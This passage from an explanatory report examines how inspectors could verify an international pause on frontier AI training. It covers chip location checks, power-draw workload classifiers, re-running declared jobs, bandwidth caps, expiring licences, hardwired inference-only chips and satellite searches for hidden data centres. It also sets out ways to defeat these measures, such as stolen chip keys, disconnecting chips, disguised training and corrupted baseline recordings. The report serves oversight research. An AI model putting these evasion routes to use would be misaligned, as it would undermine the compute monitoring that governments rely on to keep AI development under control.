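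Landmarks in or next to the facility would help. Inspectors could also watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, as IAPS suggests. Moving a chip 50 km along a cable would change its reply time by about half a millisecond. Changes in internet routing can have the same effect, so such a shift would justify a visit but not an accusation.

### Satellites, beacons, tags and trackers

Radio methods locate a chip far more precisely than reply times do, but most are easier to fool. The precision figures below come from IAPS, except those for shipment trackers, which are based on the satellite and mobile signals that such trackers normally use.

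| Method | Precision | Reception in a data centre | Exposure to false signals | Cost | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply times | 10 to 1,000 km | Good, over the ordinary network | Low while the key stays secret | Under $1 million for the whole scheme | The chip's own security hardware |
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 m | Poor without an outdoor antenna | High for ordinary civilian signals | A receiver and antenna per chip, server or site | Chip, server or building |
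| Mobile masts and wifi | 50 to 500 m | Uncertain, because of metal and interference | High | An antenna and radio per unit | Chip or server |
| Radio tags | 1 cm to 100 m from a reader | Good where someone has installed readers | Moderate, and an owner can remove the tag | Cheap tags, plus readers at every site | Server or chip casing |
| Shipment trackers | Tens to hundreds of metres | Often poor once indoors | As for satellite and mobile signals | A small device per crate | Crate or server casing |

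A chip could use satellite positioning, as phones do, but ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS mentions that researchers demonstrated this for about $200. Receivers that resist false signals exist, but they usually need extra parts, such as several antennas, and AI chips have little spare room. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that owners of data centres near a sensitive border could install antennas for Galileo, the European satellite system, which offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. The satellites would then give a precise location, and the reply times would check it independently.

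IAPS rejects radio tags because they work only over short distances and need readers in every data centre, but says they could make sense if there were already an agreement to use them everywhere. A moratorium would be roughly that kind of agreement, and its inspectors would already be in the data centres. Because a tag can prove only its own location, inspectors would have to attach it so that removing it would break it, and watch the racks with cameras.

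A tracker in the shipping crate can locate chips in transit, when the other methods fail. Chips in transit have no power or network connection, so they cannot answer a landmark. The tracker has its own battery and can follow the shipment to its real destination, even if a broker has lied about where it is going. It is mostly useless once the buyer unpacks the servers. Inspectors could fit trackers openly during the 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft requires before a move. They would then expect a first reply from the chips at the new site soon after the truck arrived.

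### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have taken up location checks as a remedy for chip smuggling. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what the bill would require. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off to their chips, and let existing security practices count as compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the bill's supporters in Congress, says it mandates location verification.

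Both descriptions can be right if "verification" includes site visits and paperwork. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows verification by facility inspections, company statements, or replies to timed signals. Only the last method would make a chip report its own location.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

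By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Since the department could choose inventory monitoring, the law could still leave many chips without any timed check.

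### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has built its own version of the check into Fleet Intelligence, software it released in 2025 mainly for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about each chip's condition to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can also use network delays to estimate where the chips are. Nvidia told Wccftech that this estimate shows the country in which a chip operates. That would be enough for export controls but not for a moratorium.

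Customers could at first choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a weak defence against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began in November 2026 to require cloud companies in the region to use the software if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

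Nvidia said then that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each had the power of three H100s, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to them.

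The requirement still closes off one easy method of smuggling, in which a front company poses as a cloud provider, passes one inspection and then ships its chips abroad. The company would now have to keep the chips running where it said they were, month after month, or explain why they had stopped reporting. How well this works will depend on whether Nvidia acts on the location data, which it does not automatically receive from every customer that uses the software.

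### The dispute over back doors

Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's products contain spyware, remote kill switches or back doors, which are hidden ways to access or control a device without the owner's permission. Nvidia has denied this (*Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*). When American lawmakers proposed tracking hardware, the company answered, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

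Fleet Intelligence seems designed to avoid the charge. Customers install the program themselves and can read its source code, and Nvidia says the program cannot switch chips off or change how they behave. IAPS makes a similar case for location checks in general, arguing that they reveal only a rough position and work only if the owner lets the chip reply. On this view, an honest owner can use the checks to prove a claim about a chip's location without letting anyone spy.

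This is a fair description of the check, but it doesn't remove the Chinese concern. Customers can read the program on the server, but they cannot easily inspect the chip's circuits and built-in code. IAPS also lists disabling chips whose location regulators cannot verify as a step they might take later. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise suggests slowing down chips that fail the check. A Chinese official could believe Nvidia's denial and still worry about what a future update would do.

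Under a moratorium, the suspicion would be mutual. The United States would also want location checks on Huawei's chips, and would need to know who put the secret keys into them. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could answer location checks on behalf of any of its chips from anywhere, and so could its government. Inspectors from both sides might have to watch the factory install the keys. Another option, which Scher and Thiergart describe for location checks on existing hardware, is to leave the chip unchanged and put a small separate processor next to it. If both countries designed that processor and checked samples of it, neither would have to trust the other's chip makers. The processor would still have to be attached so that nobody could separate it from the chip without being detected.

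### Where the checks fail

The oldest chips are the hardest to cover. IAPS thinks that recent Nvidia and AMD chips probably have the security hardware needed for a location check and could get the rest through a software update. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software offers cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor chips from the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not provide the same proof that a reply comes from the chip in question. Smugglers would also have no reason to install even a perfect update, so it would not help find the roughly one million chips that may be missing from the records.

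A stolen key is worse than a missing one because it gives false reassurance about where a chip is. Whoever extracts the key can put it in another device near the landmark, which will reply on time while the real chip runs somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem of the method, and expect that chips would need better protection against tampering. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A global registry would have to tell millions of chips apart, many of them of the same model, and nobody yet knows how accurate the method would be at that scale.

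Location checks by themselves are much better evidence against a smuggler than against a state. IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter companies that fear discovery and to catch some of the others. It considers treaty verification against a determined state harder, because the hardware or software would have to be provably secure. A government has laboratories that can open chips, and it can keep the same chips for years.

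An owner can also disconnect the chip from the internet. A forbidden training run needs fast links between its own chips but no internet connection, so the hidden cluster would never have to respond to a location check. Inspectors would see only that some chips had stopped replying, which also happens for innocent reasons. If 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed every year, about 14 would go silent on an average day. Someone who wanted 290 chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP could pass them off as ordinary failures over three weeks.

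The owner of a chip that stops reporting must therefore be required to reconnect it within a few days or show the broken chip to an inspector, who would check its identity. Each of the 290 missing chips would then leave a gap in the register, and inspectors would discover the first before the owner had collected the rest. The landmarks could not show where the chips had gone, but inspectors would know which site they came from and roughly when they left. Without the rule, the owner could take as long as they liked to remove the chips, and the system would record each removal as a breakdown.

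A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing or for whom. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without moving them. A chip can also stay in its declared data centre, respond to every landmark server on time and still be part of a forbidden training run.

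## Can inspectors tell whether a known chip is training a model?

Inspectors can probably recognise ordinary training if they have access to the building. In tests published in 2026, researchers distinguished training from other work on a single chip about 97% of the time, using a sensor clamped around its power cable. Training is harder to recognise across a whole data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors, or when it consists mostly of inference, as one important kind does.

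### How training differs from inference

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on some examples. In the backward pass, it works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and in the optimizer update it adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. The chip spends that phase mostly moving data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

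AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes two phases of inference. The chip first reads the whole prompt in one pass, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and spends most of that phase waiting for data from memory. The arithmetic units run at less than 10% of capacity during writing, according to Yuan and Long's *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). A chip that mainly writes answers therefore looks quite different from one that is training a model, but a chip that mainly reads long documents looks more similar.

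Training also takes more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the chips have to store a correction for each weight and the intermediate results of the forward pass. Inference requires storing only the weights and a record of the conversation so far.

Training and inference differ most in the traffic between chips. In training, every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. The cables that carry these results between server racks can move about 400 gigabytes per second, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. Inference mostly moves text. The essay uses Google's published token counts to estimate that a rack with the power of 100 H100s takes in about 20 kilobytes of text per second, which is 20 million times less than the cables can carry.

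### Why reinforcement learning is the main difficulty

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers use this method to improve models at tasks such as programming. Most of the computation goes into producing and scoring the attempts. Producing them is inference, and only the updates to the model's weights look like training.

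A sensor could therefore correctly detect that a chip is doing inference even though that inference contributes to a forbidden training run. The updates need far fewer chips and could happen at another site. Inspectors would have to find out which model was running, who had requested its answers and where those answers went. This is a practical problem for the MIRI draft, which allows inference on old models but bans post-training, including reinforcement learning, above 10^23 FLOP.

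One crude remedy is to leave companies no spare computing power for training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could temporarily require companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers. Inspectors would then have to check that the customers were real, but that is a more familiar kind of audit.

If models became so dangerous that running them also had to be controlled, inspectors might have to read what the models write. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that inspectors then either look for forbidden uses, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan prompts, outputs and the model's use of other programs. Such scanning would expose users' private conversations and companies' confidential work, so it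 would probably meet more resistance than a sensor on a power cable.

### Five ways to check

Each method gives inspectors a different kind of evidence and requires the owner to give up something different.

| Method | What it can establish | Access required | Readiness | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | What staff are working on, and whether anyone moves chips or cables | Buildings, staff, code and logs | Usable now | Potentially almost everything |
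| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity resembles training | The chip's power supply | Tests on single chips | The type of work, and possibly the model's design |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared job produced its declared results | Code, weights and data | Early prototypes | The model itself, unless a trusted site protects it |
| Bandwidth limits | Whether chips can exchange enough data for conventional training | Network cables | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Very little |
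| Expiring licences | Whether a chip can keep working without approval | The chip's built-in software and keys | Designs only | Very little |

#### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors could start work immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They would see about as much as a company's own head of security does. They could walk around the buildings and read internal messages, work logs, code and data from the chips, but could not change anything.

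In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to continuous monitoring of data centres by inspectors or cameras. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. A camera can show whether someone has reconnected a cable or carried out a box of storage drives, but not what a chip is computing.

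This access would be very effective against a company that wanted to hide a large project from its own government, because many employees would have to lie consistently, for months, to people who shared their offices. It would be less effective against a state, which could keep the forbidden work on separate systems and show the inspectors only innocent logs. The inspectors would also learn trade secrets that their own governments would like to have. Each side might therefore accept inspectors in commercial laboratories but refuse them at military sites.

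#### Sensors on the power supply

Chips already report their own power use, temperature and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to classify 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated ones. The software learned from more than 1,400 recordings totaling over 100 hours. It averaged about 98% accuracy against types of disguise it had not seen, but caught the hardest type only 43% of the time. A more basic weakness is that the chip's owner controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones.

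Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by measuring the electric current from outside. They put a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

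They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, without having seen the disguise it was tested on. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would make a forbidden run more expensive even if they evaded detection.

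A classifier of this kind learns from examples of cheating, so it may miss a method that a violator has newly invented. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach on one H200. He recorded the chip's supply current while it was idle or doing permitted inference, then flagged any later activity that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

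If 100,000 chips in a large data centre each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the monitors would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That projection is based on a single false alarm, so the real rate could be several times higher or lower. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate groups of chips that repeatedly triggered alarms together, since a large training run keeps many chips busy for weeks.

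The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and later miss it, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control the machines during the recording. Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, while Gargiulo and Kulp used models with 4 billion to 21 billion, and frontier models are larger still. He did not test the monitor against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool it.

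Power readings are much worse at showing how much a chip has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the energy that a meter records over some period as:

E = r_d·C_d + r_h·C_h + E_0

Here C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h is the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are their energy per operation, and E_0 is all other energy, such as the energy an idle chip uses. The meter shows only the total, E. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, operations in the same number format used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. An honest owner's operations might use 2.19 picojoules each, so inspectors have to accept a reading that high. If the declared operations actually used only 1.10, the rest of the energy could have gone into hidden computation.

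Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a chip could do hidden work equal to 1.16 times its full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed one because the hidden work could use a faster format. This is an upper bound, and a real cheater might not be able to achieve all the favourable conditions at once. But a schedule the researchers constructed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

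If the 0.059 also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could hide up to 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in two days but would need more than five years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Energy readings could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not one of 10^24 FLOP.

These results are consistent with the good detection rates because Kimpson's probe sampled about 200,000 times per second to detect the rhythm of training, while the energy calculation uses only the total. The rhythm carries more information, but it also reveals more about the owner's work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. Owners would probably want a sealed monitor that analysed the signal on site and sent out only alarms.

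#### Re-running declared work

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors could check a training declaration by repeating some of the computation. Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version called compute accounting. The owner records every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun a random sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. The owner must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

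The number of random checks inspectors need depends heavily on the legal limit. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a forbidden run and records it as ordinary inference. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 79% of the site's chip-hours, so two random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.08%, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks for a similar chance. If each check covered one chip-hour, those checks would cover less than 0.2% of what the site computes in a day.

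A matching result proves that the declared job ran, but not that nothing else ran alongside it. Inspectors would also have to measure how much time and memory the declared jobs needed and compare this with what the site has. They could test for spare memory by requiring the owner to fill it with random data and then requesting pieces of that data at short notice. A chip using the memory for something else could not answer in time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tested timing and memory challenges on chips whose software inspectors cannot trust, and found that delayed responses revealed when a chip was busy with other work.

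Re-running also has to be very precise to stop reinforcement learning. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the unexplained share of output in current prototypes at about 1%. Its author would be confident of slowing training substantially only if inspectors achieved at least one of the following:

- They account for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory.
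- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They reduce the unexplained share of output to below 0.01%.

These thresholds are rough guesses from about a week of study. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them, but later added that checks on memory and output were probably workable at short notice.

Access may be a bigger obstacle than precision. Re-running a job requires the model's weights and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that a data centre both governments would trust with these secrets is "a tall order".

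#### Limits on traffic between chips

Inspectors can also make training impractical, without looking at the work, by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods. In their example, the 128 chips in a group have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to anything outside. The group could run a large model and send out its answers, but could not exchange training updates with other groups fast enough for practical training.

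Suppose each training step requires a group to send 10 gigabytes of updates. At 400 gigabytes per second, sending them takes a fortieth of a second. If the connection were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, which would still be enough for text, it would take 28 hours, and a thousand steps would take more than three years. The Alignment Forum essay estimates that inspectors could install such limits securely with a year's notice.

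The limits reveal almost nothing about the owner's work, which should make them easier for rivals to accept. But they would interfere with legitimate services that produce video or other large files. They would also slow conventional training, which relies on constant communication, much more than newer methods that exchange data far less often, or reinforcement learning, which needs even less communication. Inspectors could combine the limits with re-running to check whether the little traffic that remained was the output of an approved model.

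#### Licences that expire

A licence would restrict a chip's use without an inspector at the site. The chip's built-in software would allow it to run only for a certain time or amount of computation, after which its owner would need a new licence, signed with a secret key. Koopmanschap and Barten find this idea in three of the eight proposals. Licensing does not show whether a chip is being used for training or inference, but inspectors could refuse to renew a licence based on what they learn by other means. Stolen chips would also stop working some weeks or months after they disappeared.

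The licence is only as secure as the hardware that enforces it. Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating in 2025, when there were no working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to existing chips, in a case that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. The processor could also compare the chip's memory with the declared job without showing the contents to anyone.

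Engineers could make the penalty milder than a complete stop. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 chip with adjustable limits on parts of its memory system. The strongest limit reduced performance by 80%. Some limits mainly slowed the reading of prompts, while others mainly slowed the writing of responses. They designed these controls to restrain a dangerous model during inference and did not test them on training. A moratorium would need a control that slowed training without slowing inference.

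Someone also has to hold the key that signs the licences. If the United States alone could renew them, it could shut down China's AI industry in a trade dispute. If both governments had to sign each licence, either could shut down the other's industry by refusing. Longer licences would reduce this danger but give a violator more time before its licence expired.

### The hardwired pause

Every method so far leaves the owner with a chip that could train a model if the checks failed. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed replacing these chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run existing models but would be impractical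 for training. The pause might last ten years.

The old chips would stay in use at first, under the kinds of checks described above. Their owners would have to register them, and Fithian expects tax records to help find them, because a business that buys $10 million worth of computers has good reason to deduct the cost. Once enough inference-only chips were available, owners would retire the old ones. Fithian and Holliday, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, write in Mint that international bodies could also run "scientific preserves", where researchers would still train models openly on the old type of chip.

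The plan is meant to catch large violations. Fithian says that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, the run would have used at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP, hundreds of times the limit in the MIRI draft. It would be hard to disguise that much computation as running models for customers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that inspectors may never detect someone who trains a small model on a single computer, so their confidence doesn't extend to a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

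#### Could an inference-only chip be made to train?

Holliday says the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. This may be difficult to do by restricting arithmetic alone, because training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Hardware that is good at inference can also be good at training. For example, Cerebras's very large chips are known for fast inference, but AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that they can train models too.

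The safest design would put the model permanently into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto company, has done this with the HC1, whose circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, but nobody had independently tested this when AI Central described the chip. Researchers at Chinese institutions, including the chip maker Cambricon, proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), so China might not have to rely on foreign designs.

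Nobody can load a new model onto such a chip. It would also be of little use for reinforcement learning, because the model making the attempts has to change as it learns. But the HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust how a model behaves. An owner could train an adapter on other hardware and load it, so inspectors would want to restrict adapters or require approval for them.

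The drawback is that each chip runs only one model. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a large piece of silicon, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the same density. They would all become obsolete when a better model appeared. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would greatly reduce this problem, since approved models would stay current for years.

Holliday mentions a more flexible chip that could load different models but refuse any that an authority had not approved. It would depend on secret keys and tamper-resistant hardware, as a licence would, and a successful attack could let every chip of that type generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Barnett and colleagues rated inference-only hardware in general as needing significant effort before real-world use. Before relying on any design, governments would need to let independent engineers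 with full access to the chip try to train a model on it.

Inspectors could at least check hardwired chips easily in the factory. The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, the two components that best identify today's AI chips. If all approved chips also did without them, any large order for those components would need an explanation. This check would not work for every inference-only design. Yuan and Long argue that chips for writing answers need more memory.

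#### How long would replacement take?

The computing power of the AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold per year, so the most recent year's production makes up about 60% of everything ever sold. If factories made inference-only chips at the most recent year's rate, they would need roughly 20 months to match the computing power of the existing stock, or less if the new chips were more efficient. Chip makers would first have to design and test these chips, which often takes two years or more. The old chips would probably need monitoring for at least three years, so the hardwired pause would need chip-use verification at the start.

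It would still stop the number of chips that can train models from growing, which is an important advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which computing power keeps increasing. As it increases, a secret project could more quickly reach the level at which both sides had stopped, so cheating becomes more tempting. In this model, cooperation could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much as assumed, but would fail from the start if monitoring cost twice as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that governments should begin replacing chips early.

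Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge other problems with their plan. It could fail if the count of existing chips is too incomplete. Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The companies that own the approved models might become monopolists, because no competitor could train a better one, and regulators would then have to stop them from exploiting customers.

### Switching chips off

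If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, they can require the owner to turn them off. Under the MIRI draft, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, inspectors would then check continuously that the chips stayed off. This is much easier than identifying a workload. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing about 60 to 100 watts, allowing for meter error, while a disconnected chip draws nothing. A power meter can therefore show that a chip is off, even if its readings cannot show how much a running chip has computed. Inspectors could also seal the power connections and point a camera at them.

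Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because the power to a whole data centre can be cut from a single point. They do not estimate its cost, but the value of the idle chips gives a minimum. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a site with 100,000 of them contains $3.1 billion worth of chips. If the chips last five years, each day of shutdown wastes about $1.7 million of that. By the same calculation, shutting down the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would waste about $125 billion a year. That figure is probably too high for the chips themselves, since many newer ones cost less for the same performance. But it leaves out the buildings, the power contracts and above all the services that businesses and individuals would lose, which could easily be worth more than the hardware.

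Shutting down every chip would therefore be an emergency measure, but shutting down a few suspicious sites would be affordable. The cost also gives owners a reason to cooperate. A company that refuses to let inspectors attach their sensors has to pay for idle machines, when it could keep its business by proving that it is only doing inference.

A government can quickly reverse a shutdown. If it expelled the inspectors and reconnected a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could pass 10^24 FLOP the same day. Inspectors who expected a long dispute would want to remove essential parts, such as the network equipment, and store them in another country. The owner would then have to replace them before training could start, which might take weeks or months.

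## Can a hidden data centre be found?

Seals, sensors and power meters work only at sites that inspectors know about. Satellites could probably find an unknown data centre with 10,000 or more H100 chips, unless its owner had disguised it. From above, a site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. To find small or disguised sites, inspectors would depend mostly on sales records, informants and spies.

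### Cooling and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this equipment as the main visible difference between a data centre and other buildings. They assume each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them make a 10-megawatt (MW) site.

A site of that size has rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. Its chips would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building surrounded by cooling towers is therefore unusual enough to justify closer inspection.

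A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. One with 100 can use ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units of the kind that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Ordinary sites with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines |
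| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

Electricity records could also help inspectors find large data centres, but they are much less useful for small ones. A data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but some of its other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. Inspectors could check each of these.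 Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 MW, but millions of other businesses have a similar load, so a list of customers that size would be useless.

A government that refused to share its utility records might still fail to keep them secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests getting grid data through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. According to the paper, a good energy measurement would probably also give a reasonable approximation of how much a site has computed. Later tests by Kimpson and colleagues cast doubt on that, but to find a hidden site, inspectors would only have to notice a large unexplained load.

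Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records, because a building that looks normal might still use an unusual amount of electricity. They call the two methods independent, but this understates the risk of false alarms. Buildings that use a lot of power need big cooling plants, which show up in satellite images, so many of the same hospitals and factories would look suspicious on both tests.

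### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

The figure comes from a single analysis. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Those numbers imply that the sample contained only four sites below 10 MW. A program that could find half of all such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't cover that range, and the real limit could be well below 10 MW.

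The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites Clymer tested. At the 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% if he tested 10 sites, but no higher than 3% if he tested 100. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one study can show only that detection is possible at this scale. It can't establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public.

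False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed data centres. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000 buildings. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so analysts would have to rule out almost all of these buildings without visiting them.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than knowing which picture to look at. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, but often needs a document such as a building permit to find the exact address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases. Epoch AI expects these to be mainly sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the size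 at which Clymer's program failed. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI relies on public information and mostly looks for sites that someone has already mentioned, whereas a government could photograph its rival's whole territory and search every image.

Repeated satellite images would help more than a single survey, because data centres are built in stages over months or years. Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. Inspectors enforcing a moratorium could do the same with new industrial buildings whose stated purpose seemed doubtful.

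### Deliberately hidden sites

Clymer's result applies to buildings that nobody was trying to disguise. If owners actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They rate satellites, aircraft and power records as partly effective for finding a concealed site with 100,000 and ineffective for finding one with 10,000.

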